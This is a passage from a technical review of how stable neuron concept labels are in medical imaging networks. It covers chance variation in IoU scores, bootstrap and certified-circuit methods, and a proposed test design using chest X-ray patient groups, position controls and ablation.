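Adding a mark with no medical meaning often changed which regions a concept depended on. The effect varied by concept and by system, so a good result for one concept is weak evidence about another. MedSAM's optic-disc explanations barely changed when the researchers added a date, but in one collection the logo reduced the overlap to 0.45.

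The figures are rough because each range rests on ten photographs per collection. Mollapour and colleagues also divided each photograph into only about seven regions, so a single region can change the overlap considerably. If two explanations each contain five regions and share four, the overlap is 4/6 = 0.67. The study measured how the outputs of whole systems depend on the image, so its results do not show how often a date or a logo would change a single unit's label.

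## How much a label moves by chance

Some labels would change even without the differences described in the previous section. If researchers drew two random sets of films from one hospital's patients and labeled the same units on each, every IoU would differ slightly because the sets show different people. For some units, that difference would be enough to change the winning concept or move the score across the cutoff.

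### Why winning scores fall back

The IoU from one set of films estimates the unit's population score, which is its score over all the patients the films could have come from. Chance raises the estimate for some concepts and lowers it for others. Network Dissection picks the concept with the highest score, which favours concepts whose estimates chance has raised. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, describe it for any choice of a best candidate from noisy estimates, and note that the bias grows when many candidates compete closely. *Valuing Winners* (2026) gives the same account of experiments that compare several treatments, where the treatment with the best result may be better than the others or may have had a lucky sample.

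Chance has a large effect in the extreme case where a unit matches all 14 concepts on a list equally badly. If each concept has a population score of 0.03, and chance adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each score, the highest of the 14 scores averages 0.047. About 91% of such units have a score above the cutoff of 0.04 and get a label. On a second set of films, the winning concept's score averages 0.03 and exceeds the cutoff only 16% of the time. With the 1,825 concepts that Bau and colleagues used in 2020, the highest score would average about 0.064.

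The bias is much smaller when one concept is far ahead of the rest, as "lung" may be for a good lung detector, so the correction Zrnic and Fithian propose shrinks as the gap between the leading concept and the others grows.

Even with a single concept on the list, units also pass the cutoff more easily when chance raises their scores. Suppose a network has 100 units with a population score of 0.08 for lungs and another 100 with 0.035, and chance errors are as before. On the first set of films, all the strong units and about 31 of the weak ones pass, giving 131 lung detectors. On the second set, the strong units pass again, but about 21 of the 31 weak ones fall below the cutoff and about 21 other weak units, which narrowly failed the first time, pass. The total is still 131, although 16% of the original detectors have lost their label.

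### Labelling as learning in reverse

In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) put a limit on how far chance can move a score. They observe that labelling a unit is roughly the reverse of training a network. Training searches for a network that fits fixed human labels, while labelling searches for a human concept that fits a fixed unit. Both searches tend to find a better fit on the images they use than on new ones. Statisticians can already bound this gap for training, and Yan and colleagues apply the same tools to labelling.

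Let $f(x)$ be the response of a unit to image $x$, $c(x)$ the presence of concept $c$ in that image, and $C$ the list of concepts. The population score is $\mathrm{sim}(f,c)$, and $\widehat{\mathrm{sim}}(f,c)$ is its estimate from the probe images $D$. Yan and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every concept on the list satisfies

$$\big|\widehat{\mathrm{sim}}(f,c) - \mathrm{sim}(f,c)\big| \leq r\!\left(f, D, \frac{\delta}{|C|}\right)$$

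The error for a single concept exceeds the margin $r(f,D,\delta)$ with probability at most $\delta$. The proof divides $\delta$ by the number of concepts. With 14 concepts and $\delta = 0.05$, each concept's error exceeds its margin with probability at most 0.05/14, or 0.36%, so the chance that any error exceeds its margin is at most 5%. The bound covers all the concepts at once, so it holds for whichever one wins and allows for the winner's curse.

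The population score of the chosen concept is therefore at most $2r$ below that of the best concept on the list. The proof requires a finite list and images drawn independently from the population. Yan and colleagues add on their project page that the score must lie between 0 and 1, as IoU does.

### The margin for IoU

For IoU, a case counts only if the unit fires on it or the concept is present. If $n$ is the number of such cases, the margin for one concept is

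$$r_{\mathrm{IoU}} = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The paper's main text defines the quantities in the denominator as shares of the dataset, which would make the margin larger than 1 at the usual confidence levels and therefore useless. The appendix uses counts, which is evidently the intended definition.

Khakzar and colleagues used 14 concepts for chest X-rays. For 14 concepts and 95% confidence, the logarithm is $\ln(2 \times 14/0.05) = \ln 560 \approx 6.33$. With 200 independent cases, the margin is $\sqrt{6.33/400} \approx 0.126$. The table also covers two other list lengths.

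| Concepts on the list | Margin with 200 independent cases | Independent cases needed for ±0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.096 | about 18,400 |
| 14 | ±0.126 | about 31,600 |
| 1,825 | ±0.167 | about 56,000 |

The number of cases affects the margin more than the length of the list does, because the length enters only through a logarithm. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

A margin of ±0.126 is three times the detection cutoff. A lung detector with an IoU of 0.15 on 200 cases could have a population score from 0.024 to 0.276, so the bound does not establish that the unit is above the cutoff. About 260 cases would be enough to establish this, but a unit with a score of 0.05 would need 31,600.

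These margins are worst cases, because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any population score and scores near 0.04 vary less than scores near 0.5. For a score of 0.04, a normal approximation with the same allowance for 14 concepts gives a margin of about ±0.04 with 200 cases. A margin of ±0.01 requires about 3,300 cases, which is a tenth of the number in the table but still more than many medical probe sets contain.

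Other scores behave differently. The AUROC of a unit (the same measure as the AUC in earlier sections) is the probability that it responds more strongly to a random image with the concept than to a random image without it. If a share $\rho$ of the $N$ images shows the concept, the margin is

$$r_{\mathrm{AUROC}} = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\rho(1-\rho)N}}$$

Rare concepts therefore have wide margins. With 1,000 independent films and 14 concepts, the margin would be ±0.12 at the pneumonia rate of the Mount Sinai films (34.2%) and ±0.52 at the NIH rate (1.2%). Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so with a margin of ±0.52 even a perfect AUROC of 1 could not be distinguished from chance.

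Yan and colleagues checked these patterns on 1,000 simulated datasets per setting. AUROC settled faster than IoU for a concept present in 5% of images, but much more slowly for one present in 0.1%. In the simulation of the rarer concept, the unit fires on 90% of the images with the concept, but its population IoU is only 0.018 because it also fires on many other images. More data would give a more precise estimate of this IoU, but the value would still be below the usual cutoff, so a precise score isn't necessarily a useful one.

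They also relabelled the units of a real network with probe sets of 100 to 50,000 photographs. One unit's label was "merchandising", "slogan" or "signage", depending on the size of the set.

### What counts as an independent case

Yan and colleagues treat each image as one case with a single yes-or-no response, whereas Network Dissection adds up pixels. Putting pixel counts into the formula would give unrealistically small margins. If lungs fill a quarter of each 224 × 224 film, 1,000 films contain about 12.5 million lung pixels, and the margin for 14 concepts shrinks to ±0.0005.

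Neighbouring pixels are not independent, however. Enlarging a 7 × 7 map produces about 1,024 pixels for every activation, so most pixels repeat information from their neighbours. The 49 activations of a film are not independent either, because they come from the same chest, position and exposure, and from overlapping patches of the film. If a unit misses part of the lungs because the film is too pale, it will probably miss the rest.

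Repeat films of one patient cause the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a probe set holds five films of each of 200 patients. Counting films gives 1,000 cases and a margin of ±0.056. If each patient's five films were identical, the set would hold only 200 independent cases, and the margin would be ±0.126. Real repeat films are similar but not identical, so the correct margin lies between the two. CheXNet's training set, with about 3.4 films per person, would have this problem if researchers used it as a probe set.

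Counting patients instead of films is safer, but the formula is then only a rough guide, because each patient contributes an area to the pooled IoU rather than a yes-or-no result. The next section covers intervals calculated by patient.

### Relabelling on resampled images

Yan and colleagues also propose measuring a label's variation without collecting more images. Their method uses the bootstrap, a standard statistical technique that imitates new samples by drawing repeatedly from the existing one. From a probe set of, say, 1,000 images, the program draws 1,000 at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so some images appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. The program labels the unit on this resample, repeats the process $K$ times and records how often it assigns each concept.

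The result can be a list of concepts instead of a single label. The program starts with the most frequent concept and adds the next most frequent until the list accounts for at least a fixed number of resamples. Yan and colleagues call this procedure Bootstrap Explanation. With 100 resamples and a target of 95, a unit labeled "lung" in 80 resamples, "heart" in 16 and "rib" in 4 gets the list "lung, heart".

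They used 100 resamples to compare Network Dissection with CLIP-Dissect on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) introduced the general method behind the mammography procedure of Salahuddin and colleagues. Both label a unit with the words that best fit the images activating it most, without using masks or considering where in the image the unit fires. CLIP-Dissect matches words to images with CLIP, a general model trained on pairs of images and texts, and its word list can be as long as the 20,000 most common English words.

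On the ResNet-50, Network Dissection gave more stable labels, which Yan and colleagues suggest may be because it uses location. Their appendix adds two networks, ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) and ConvNeXt-Base (a newer convolutional network). The table shows how often, on average, a unit received its most common label, and how many concepts it took to cover 90% of the resamples.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Base |
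|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label, Network Dissection | 79.2% | 91.3% | 27.8% |
| Most common label, CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% | 51.2% | 53.7% |
| Concepts for 90%, Network Dissection | 2.08 | 1.34 | 6.99 |
| Concepts for 90%, CLIP-Dissect | 3.11 | 5.93 | 5.61 |

The finding does not hold for ConvNeXt-Base, where Network Dissection assigned its most common label in only 27.8% of resamples. Researchers studying a medical network therefore can't assume that the ResNet-50 figure is typical of their own network.

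The method with the steadier labels is also not necessarily the more accurate one. Oikarinen and Weng tested both methods on the output units of a scene classifier, where the correct label is the name of the scene. Among the 267 units whose names were on the list, CLIP-Dissect found the exact name for 58.05% and Network Dissection for 43.82%. That test used a different network and layer.

The ResNet-50 figures give a rough baseline for the changes Ramaswamy and colleagues found between ADE20k and Pascal, where about half the labelled units changed label. On average, about a fifth of a unit's resamples gave a label other than its most common one. Two resamples would disagree more often than that, since either can differ from the most common label. Chance may therefore explain a considerable part of the changes between datasets, although Ramaswamy and colleagues counted only units above the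 cutoff, whose labels are probably steadier. Bootstrapping ADE20k on their network would give a proper baseline.

Resampling takes little extra computation because the network processes each image only once. For CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt-Base, 100 resamples added about 30% to the running time.

### Does the list contain the right concept?

Yan and colleagues also claim a guaranteed minimum probability that the list contains the "desired" concept, meaning the candidate concept with the highest population score. For the unit that responds to any dark region, the desired concept could well be "lung", so the guarantee concerns the best match among the candidates rather than what the unit responds to.

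The guarantee assumes that the desired concept beats every other by at least a gap $\Delta$. With a wide gap, a single set of images is unlikely to produce the wrong winner, and the probability $p$ of a wrong winner follows from the margin. If every concept has $n$ independent cases, the IoU formula gives

$$p = 2|C|\,e^{-n\Delta^2/2}$$

With 14 concepts, 1,000 cases and a gap of 0.10, $p$ is 0.19. With a gap of 0.08, the formula gives a value above 1, so there is no guarantee. Real gaps can be far smaller. Unit 383 in the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues scored 0.069 for "bed" and 0.064 for "curtain" on ADE20k, a gap of 0.005. The guarantee is weakest for units with two close candidates, which are also the most likely to change their label.

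The formulas have errors as well. Let $k$ be the number of resamples whose label is on the list. The main text gives the minimum probability as

$$\sum_{i=0}^{K-k-1} \binom{K}{i} p^i (1-p)^{K-i}$$

while the appendix, which contains the proof, has $p$ and $1-p$ the other way round. For 100 resamples, 95 of them on the list, and $p = 0.05$, the main text's formula gives 44% and the appendix's practically zero. If all 100 resamples agree, neither sum has any terms, so the guaranteed probability is zero for the most stable units.

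Correcting the algebra in the proof would strengthen its guarantee. If the desired concept is missing from a list that covers 95 of 100 resamples, at most 5 resamples produced it, so at least 95 produced a wrong concept. This would almost never happen in independent trials with a 5% chance of error, so the guarantee should be close to 100%.

But all 100 resamples come from the same probe set, so they are not independent trials. The probability $p$ describes a fresh set of images from the population. If the probe set by chance favours the wrong concept, most of the resamples will favour it too. So if the chance of a misleading probe set is 5%, the chance that the list omits the right concept can be nearly 5%, however many resamples the program draws.

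When two concepts have exactly equal population scores, one of them will still lead by chance by more than 1.645 standard errors in about 10% of probe sets. The bootstrap centres its resamples on that lead, so the leading concept wins at least 95% of them and is the only one on the list. The label then looks almost certain, even though a new set of images would change it half the time.

Hall and Miller (2009) prove more generally, in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, that the standard bootstrap gives the wrong distribution of ranks when items are nearly tied, because the resamples carry over the noise of the original sample. More data does not fix this if the gap between items is about as small as the sampling error. Using resamples much smaller than the original set reduces the problem, but the analyst has to choose their size.

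Despite these objections, Yan and colleagues' bound on the scores still holds for independent images and a fixed unit. Their bootstrap also remains useful for finding unstable labels, since a label that changes when the program resamples the same images is unlikely to be reliable on new ones. Hall and Miller found that the bootstrap often identifies the right set of possible ranks even when it gets their probabilities wrong. A list such as "lung, heart" is therefore worth publishing as plausible candidates, but without a probability.

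### Dropping units whose role changes

Another approach is to discard the units that depend on the choice of images. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) does this for circuits, small groups of units that are enough on their own for a network to recognise, say, a crocodile. Researchers find a circuit by scoring units on example images and keeping the highest scorers, so the circuit, like a concept label, can change with the images. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that small changes in the input data can lead to very different circuits.

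Anani and colleagues start with 50 photographs of a class and delete each one with a probability of 60%, which leaves about 20. They select a circuit using the photographs that are left and repeat this 1,000 times. A unit stays in the final circuit only if the evidence shows that it would be selected more than 95% of the time. If it would be left out more than 95% of the time, they count it as outside the circuit. They make no decision about the other units and leave them out of the final circuit too.

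The rule comes with a mathematical guarantee, which is simple to follow for one changed photograph. In 60% of the random deletions, the changed photograph is gone and the selection comes out as before. The change can therefore affect at most 40% of the selections. A unit that had more than 95% of them keeps more than 55%, which is still a majority. For $r$ changed photographs, a deletion probability $p_{\mathrm{del}}$ and a threshold $\tau$ in place of 95%, the same reasoning gives

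$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1.5-\tau)}{\ln p_{\mathrm{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

With the values above, the ratio is 1.17, so the guarantee covers one changed photograph out of 50. The proof shows only that the majority stays the same, so a unit could fall from 96% to 56% after one change and drop out of the circuit, which the theorem as stated rules out. Larger guarantees need more images. Deleting 99% of the images extends the guarantee to 59 changes, but the method then needs about 1,000 photographs per class to work well.

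The researchers tested circuits from ResNet-101 by switching off all other units at the output of each of its four blocks. They report each method's accuracy at its best circuit size.

| Test photographs | Whole network | Ordinary circuit | Stable units only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| OOD-CV, objects in unusual settings | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| ImageNet-A, photographs chosen to fool classifiers | 7% | 60% | 94% |

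The ImageNet test uses the same photographs the researchers used to choose the circuits, so it is weak evidence of how they perform on new images. The other two tests use new images, and the stable units did clearly better on them. But the researchers tested each circuit only on photographs of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to every picture would score 100%. This may be partly why circuits beat the whole network by so much.

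Some examples suggest that the method drops the right units. In the circuit for "digital watch", the units it kept responded to watch faces, and many of those it dropped responded to hands and wrists. In a chest X-ray network, the method might also drop a unit that responds to a metal token in some of the films, but it would keep the unit if the token were in every film.

Anani and colleagues also reselected circuits on the shifted collections and compared them with those from ImageNet. Their method generally gave more overlap than the ordinary one, though both varied widely on a collection of objects outside ImageNet's categories. Of their tests, this one comes closest to a test of label stability, because it selects units from the same network separately on two sets of images.

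The idea is easy to apply to Network Dissection. Researchers could repeat the labeling 1,000 times, each time deleting a random 60% of the probe films, and publish a label only if the same concept scores highest in more than 95% of the runs. Unit 383 would probably lose its label under this rule. The published list would be shorter, and its labels would depend less on particular films.

### What resampling leaves out

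Resampling only reuses films from the original set, so it can't show how a unit responds to patients outside that set. If all the films come from one hospital, it also can't show how the labels would change with a different population.

The bound by Yan and colleagues assumes that the unit is fixed before anyone draws the probe images. That assumption fails when the probe images were also training images, because training fits the unit to them. The unit's scores on those images may be too high, and the margin does not account for this because it covers only sampling error. Probing with more training images would narrow the margin, but the score may still not apply to new patients.

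Resampling can also fail to detect that a label depends on memorised films. Suppose a unit's label depends on five memorised films out of 1,000, and any one of them is enough to produce it. A bootstrap resample omits all five only about 0.7% of the time, so the label appears in more than 99% of resamples. Deleting 60% of the films at random removes all five in 7.8% of cases, so the label would fail a 95% rule. With ten such films, random deletion removes them all in only 0.6% of cases, and the label would pass.

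Bootstrap resampling of the training films can't show whether a label will hold on new patients' films. For the body-part labels of Ngan and colleagues, a unit had to hit a region on more than 280 of 400 training films. A hilum unit with 300 hits would pass again in about 99% of resamples. One with 285 hits would pass in about 69%, so resampling would correctly mark it as borderline. But if the unit with 300 hits found the hilum in only 40% of new patients' films, it would still pass in about 99% of resamples, because they are drawn only from the 400 training films.

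## Measurements that would establish a stable label

A laboratory has to score a hilum unit on new patients' films to learn whether it still responds to the hilum. A lower score could come from chance, training or a change of hospital, and a unit tied to one spot in the frame could score well without responding to the hilum. The test proposed below is meant to tell these cases apart. Its parts come from published studies, but no group appears to have run them together on a medical network.

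### Dividing the patients

The lungs are the easiest concept to start with because many lung outlines already exist. *CheXmask* (Gaggion, Mosquera and colleagues, 2024) provides outlines of the lungs and heart for 657,566 frontal chest X-rays from five public collections. A network called HybridGNet drew them by predicting points along each organ's edge. One of the five, PadChest, comes from a Spanish hospital and covers more than 67,000 patients. If 60,000 of these patients have a usable frontal film, the laboratory could assign them at random to four groups.

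| Group | Patients | Does the network train on them? | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15,000 | Yes | Choosing labels and thresholds |
| B | 15,000 | Yes | Scoring the labels on other training films |
| H | 15,000 | No | Scoring the labels on held-out films |
| V | 15,000 | No | Choosing between versions of the network |

The laboratory then takes these steps, using one film per patient whenever it labels or scores units:

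1. Train the network on A and B, and use V to decide when to stop.
2. Compute each unit's activation threshold and label on A, and change neither afterwards.
3. Score each unit against its label on B and on H, once with the frozen threshold and once with a re-estimated one.
4. Label all the units afresh on B and on H, without using the labels from A.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 on films from another hospital.

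The left and right lung have to be separate concepts because 0.5% of the pixels can't cover enough of both lungs to reach an IoU of 0.04.

Neither B nor H is used to choose the labels, which is what *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* recommends for images used to check a label. Apart from chance, B and H differ only in that the network trained on B, so if the labels from A fit B clearly better than H, training is the likely cause. The groups also need equal numbers of patients, because labels from a larger group contain less random error and agree better with the labels from A, whether or not the network trained on that group.

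Results might be worse on H only because its patients happened to be more difficult. The laboratory can check this by training a second network on A and H and holding out B. The units of the two networks don't correspond, so they can't be compared one by one. But if the held-out group does worse by a similar amount in both networks, the choice of patients does not explain the difference.

The two thresholds in step 3 help explain a lost label.

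| Frozen threshold | Re-estimated threshold | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Label kept | Label kept | Responses of about the same strength still lie on the lung |
| Label lost | Label kept | The strongest responses still lie on the lung but are weaker |
| Label kept | Label lost | Something else, such as a metal token, now produces stronger responses than the lung |
| Label lost | Label lost | The label no longer fits |

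The laboratory could use the NIH collection for the other hospital. It has 112,120 frontal films of 30,805 patients and also has CheXmask outlines. *Mask of Truth*, a study of how classifiers depend on different regions of medical images, combined PadChest with 22,004 NIH test films in this way. About half the labels changed in the comparison by Ramaswamy and colleagues, but its probe images differed far more than two hospitals' chest films do, so a similar loss here would be a bad result.

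Few units can switch labels because the lungs and heart provide only three concepts. Testing labels such as "consolidation" would require outlines of the disease in all the groups, and CheXmask has none.

### Counting the labels that survive

Suppose the layer has 512 units, of which 40 are lung detectors on A, 30 on H, and 26 on both.

| | Lung detector on H | Not a lung detector on H | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
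| Lung detector on A | 26 | 14 | 40 |
| Not a lung detector on A | 4 | 468 | 472 |
| Total | 30 | 482 | 512 |

The raw agreement is the share of units with the same result on both groups, (26 + 468)/512 = 96%. Retention is the share of the original lung detectors that remain, 26/40 = 65%. Cohen's kappa compares the raw agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that two unrelated lists of 40 and 30 units would reach by chance:

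$$p_e = \frac{40}{512}\cdot\frac{30}{512} + \frac{472}{512}\cdot\frac{482}{512} \approx 0.8724$$

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.9648 - 0.8724}{1 - 0.8724} \approx 0.72$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

The raw agreement is high because 468 of the 494 matching units are not lung detectors on either group. If all 40 detectors had lost their label on H and no new ones had appeared, the raw agreement would still be 92%, while retention and kappa would both be zero. Raw agreement also rises with the size of the layer. If the layer had 1,024 units and the same detector counts, raw agreement would be 98%, while kappa would barely change, rising to 0.73.

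Retention measures how often a label such as "lung detector" still applies, which is probably what a reader of a published label wants to know. It leaves out the four units that are lung detectors only on H, which kappa counts as disagreements. It also depends on the number of detectors on H. With only 30 there, retention of the original 40 could not have exceeded 75%.

Whether 65% is good depends on how many labels survive on B. Suppose 36 units are lung detectors on B, and 32 of them are among the 40 lung detectors on A. Retention is 80% and kappa is 0.83. A fifth of the labels disappear even among films the network trained on, because of chance and the way the labels were chosen. The further drop from 80% to 65% suggests an effect of training. This baseline has to come from the network under test, since Yan and colleagues found that the labels of three networks differed greatly in how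 well they survived resampling.

Retention and kappa depend on the 0.04 cutoff, but a rank correlation does not. Spearman's coefficient is 1 if the units have the same order by IoU on both groups. Suppose five lung detectors score 0.150, 0.090, 0.060, 0.045 and 0.041 on A, and every score is 20% lower on H. The order is unchanged, so the coefficient is 1, but the last two units fall below the cutoff and retention is 60%. If the coefficient is high and retention is low, probably either the detectors weakened overall or organ size changed. If both are low, the order of the units has changed, and the label is a poor guide to which units respond to lungs.

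### Intervals and a margin

The bootstrap that Yan and colleagues propose resamples images. In medicine, the program should draw patients instead, and take all of a patient's films together if the laboratory uses several. For each unit and patient $j$, it stores the number of pixels $I_j$ shared by the firing mask and the lung mask, and the number $U_j$ covered by either. For every resample it then computes

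$$\mathrm{IoU}^* = \frac{\sum_j I_j}{\sum_j U_j}$$

over the patients drawn. A thousand resamples need no new run of the network. The program resamples B and H separately and records the difference between their scores each time. The labels and thresholds stay as they were on A, so the winner's curse affects neither side of the comparison.

An interval for the difference lets the laboratory decide whether a label is stable enough, provided it has fixed an equivalence margin in advance. This is the largest drop that would still leave the label useful, such as 0.02 for a unit that scores 0.08 on B. The scores count as equivalent only if the whole 90% interval lies inside the margin, which corresponds to a test at the 5% level. Some invented results for a margin of ±0.02:

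| 90% interval for the score on H minus the score on B | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −0.012 to −0.002 | Equivalent, although the score did fall |
| −0.045 to +0.010 | Undecided, the data are too few |
| −0.050 to −0.030 | Not equivalent |

In the undecided case, the interval includes zero, so an ordinary significance test would find no difference, and a report could mistakenly call the unit stable. A laboratory with few patients could make this mistake with almost any unit.

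Retention also needs a margin, for example 10 percentage points between B and H, or four of 40 detectors. The hypothetical drop from 80% to 65% is six detectors, which exceeds the margin, but the laboratory could call the drop too large only if the entire interval for it lay beyond 10 points.

### Which score to use

So far the test has relied on IoU. Some other common scores would not reveal a bad label. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) shows this by applying two sanity checks to 18 measures of how well a concept fits a unit. Both checks start with a concept that fits the unit and then damage its labels. The Missing Labels Test deletes a random half of the labels, which makes the concept too narrow. The Extra Labels Test adds labels to random images until the concept is twice as common, which makes it too broad. A usable score should fall in both tests.

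The table shows how a score can fail, using an example in which a finding appears in 10 of 10,000 films and a unit fires on exactly those 10. Every score therefore starts at 1. The last two columns give the published share of real units in image and language models whose score fell by more than 0.001.

| Score | Example, half the labels deleted | Example, labels doubled | Real units, half deleted | Real units, doubled |
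|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 | 93.62% | 99.81% |
| Precision (share of firing films with the finding) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 98.66% | 0.00% |
| Coverage (share of films with the finding on which the unit fires) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 45.73% | 99.81% |
| Accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.9990 | 23.79% | 70.37% |
| AUROC | 0.9997 | 0.75 | 52.81% | 99.99% |

The study calls the second row "recall", the third "precision" and the last "inverse AUC". These names are easy to misread because the study treats the concept as a prediction of the unit's activity, whereas radiologists would more naturally treat the unit as a detector of the concept.

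Accuracy fails because in nearly all the films the finding is absent and the unit doesn't fire, and these films count as correct whatever happens to the labels. AUROC has a similar weakness when labels are missing. IoU ignores those films and passes. F1, Pearson's correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC (the area under the curve of precision against coverage) also pass. Spearman's correlation fails both tests when used to compare a unit with a concept across images, but this doesn't rule out using it, as above, to compare the IoU scores of many units on two groups of patients.

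Precision never fell when the labels doubled, because a concept that is too broad still includes everything on which the unit fires. A unit that detects the left lung would have perfect precision for "chest". Testing whether a lung detector fires on lung tissue and little else therefore requires IoU as well as precision. Having experts name units from their strongest images, as in the mammography study by Wu and colleagues, has the same problem, since "breast tissue" would fit every patch. Showing radiologists only the top held-out images would not reveal that a name is too general.

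In a test on units whose correct concept was known, such as the output units of a classifier, Pearson's correlation separated correct from incorrect names best, with an average AUPRC of 0.88 compared with 0.81 for IoU. This is probably because correlation uses the full range of activations, while IoU uses only whether they exceed a threshold. Reporting both metrics would take little extra work. Passing the two sanity checks is only a minimum requirement.

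### The position control

High overlap is easy to reach because lungs lie in nearly the same place in every frontal X-ray. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this for saliency maps, heatmaps of the pixels that influenced a network's output, in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They trained networks to recognise a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) or pneumonia on chest X-rays and compared eight kinds of heatmap with expert outlines. They also averaged all the outlines from the training and validation X-rays into a single map and used it as the prediction for every test X-ray.

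For pneumothorax, this average map, which is identical for every patient, reached an AUPRC of 0.142. XRAI heatmaps were significantly better at 0.224, three other kinds of heatmap were no different and four were worse. For pneumonia, the average map reached 0.465, and again only XRAI was better, at 0.519.

The corresponding control for units is to score each one against another patient's lung mask. Let $\pi(i)$ be a different patient chosen at random for patient $i$:

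$$\mathrm{IoU}^{\text{swap}}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_i |M_k(\mathbf{x}_i) \cap L_c(\mathbf{x}_{\pi(i)})|}{\sum_i |M_k(\mathbf{x}_i) \cup L_c(\mathbf{x}_{\pi(i)})|}$$

A unit that responds to the lung itself should score higher with the patient's own mask than with another patient's, but the difference may be small. Suppose two patients' left lungs each fill 12% of the frame and overlap on 10% of it. One unit fires on 0.5% of the pixels, spread evenly over the patient's own left lung. Another fires on the same number of pixels at a fixed spot inside the overlap. The last column gives the scores after the laboratory has shifted the films and their masks so that half of the fixed spot lies outside the lung.

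| Unit | Own mask | Another patient's mask | Own mask, shifted film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to the lung | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.042 |
| Fires at a fixed spot | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.020 |

Swapping the masks lowers the genuine lung unit's score by only about a sixth, so the comparison needs many patients. Shifting the film separates the units much more clearly, but it leaves an empty strip at the edge that a unit might respond to. Real films with the lungs in an unusual place avoid this problem. According to Gaggion and colleagues, the Vietnamese collection VinDr-CXR has zoomed-out films that include both arms, although the lung outlines are less reliable on them.

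The laboratory should run the position control on both B and H. If own masks give a higher IoU than swapped masks on B but not on H, the unit no longer follows the lung in new patients, even if its ordinary IoU has hardly changed.

### Untrained networks and random masks

Some units may overlap the lungs without having learned anything, since even random kernels can respond to dark areas or edges. The laboratory can check this by giving the network random weights and labelling its units on A. If 35 of 512 random units qualify as lung detectors, finding 40 in the trained network is little evidence of learning. Khakzar and colleagues found more detectors in their severity networks after training than before, but those networks had already been pretrained on CheXpert or ImageNet. Their comparison therefore shows the effect of the additional training and doesn't provide a random-weight baseline.

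Arun and colleagues tested heatmaps on networks with randomised weights. XRAI, their best heatmap method, failed a similarity test because, even after they randomised every layer, its maps still resembled the originals more than the maps of two different films resemble each other. However, its maps overlapped the expert outlines significantly better with trained weights than with random ones. A laboratory should therefore compare the overlap scores of the trained and untrained networks as well as the similarity of their maps.

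Random concept masks test whether the labels reflect the concepts they name. If the program places a lung-sized mask at a new random position on each film, a unit that fires on 0.5% of the pixels scores about 0.005, far below the cutoff, so the control is almost impossible to fail. A harder control uses a random region at the same position on every film, because any unit that favours part of the frame can score well on some region of this kind. If as many units are labelled detectors of these regions as of lungs, the labels show only that units tend to fire in particular parts of the image.

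### Ablation on both groups

The controls concern where a unit fires, so a claim that the network uses its lung detectors in new patients also needs ablation on both B and H. The laboratory switches off the 40 lung detectors chosen on A and measures how much the score for, say, pleural effusion changes. Because removing any 40 units does some damage, it then does the same with 40 randomly chosen unlabeled units of similar average activation, and repeats this a hundred times with different units.

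| Units switched off | Average fall in the effusion score on B | On H, stable case | On H, unstable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 lung detectors | 1.20 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| 40 random units | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the invented stable case, the lung detectors have a larger effect than random units, by 0.70 on B and 0.65 on H. In the unstable case, their extra effect on H is almost zero.

In the last convolutional layer of a chest X-ray DenseNet, the weights are fixed, so the effect of a single unit changes between the groups in exact proportion to its average activation:

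$$\frac{\Delta_{k,c}(H)}{\Delta_{k,c}(B)} = \frac{\bar f_k(H)}{\bar f_k(B)}$$

If the activations in that layer are never negative, integrated gradients, which Khakzar and colleagues used to measure their units' contributions, give the same size of effect. Activations in earlier layers pass through further layers, so the laboratory has to rerun the network with the units switched off.

The average fall in score may not reflect the effect on diagnosis. If a unit adds 0.4 to every patient's effusion score, removing it lowers all the scores equally, so the ranking of patients and the AUC stay the same. The laboratory should also report the change in AUC.

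Ablation can also miss a change in what a unit detects. A unit with the same average activation on B and H has the same average effect on the score, even if it fires on the lungs in one group and on metal tokens in the other. An unchanged effect supports the label only if the unit's precision and the position of its activation are also unchanged.

Evidence against stability would include retention that is lower on H than on B by more than the margin, a position gap that appears on B but not on H, or an extra ablation effect that disappears on H. If the gap is missing on both B and H, the unit behaves consistently and the label was wrong from the start. If labels disappear equally often on B and H, training is not the cause, and a larger group A might have produced better labels. If labels survive on H but not at the second hospital, they hold only for films like those from the first hospital.

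### When the lung masks are uncertain

Every IoU in this test depends on lung outlines that could be wrong. Gaggion and colleagues had two physicians correct HybridGNet's outlines on 50 films from each collection. The Dice scores between the two physicians' lung masks ranged from 0.962 for CheXpert to 0.983 for VinDr-CXR. Both physicians started from the network's outline instead of drawing their own, which probably made them agree more. *A Generic Approach to Lung Field Segmentation from Chest Radiographs* (2018) reports an agreement of 0.95 between observers for outlines that include the part of the lung behind the heart.

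These figures are high, but small disagreements still matter near the cutoff. The left-lung unit with an IoU of 0.0417 loses its label if 5% of its firing pixels fall outside the mask. A second physician's mask of the same size, with a Dice score of 0.95 against the first, would remove the label even though the unit and the film are unchanged.

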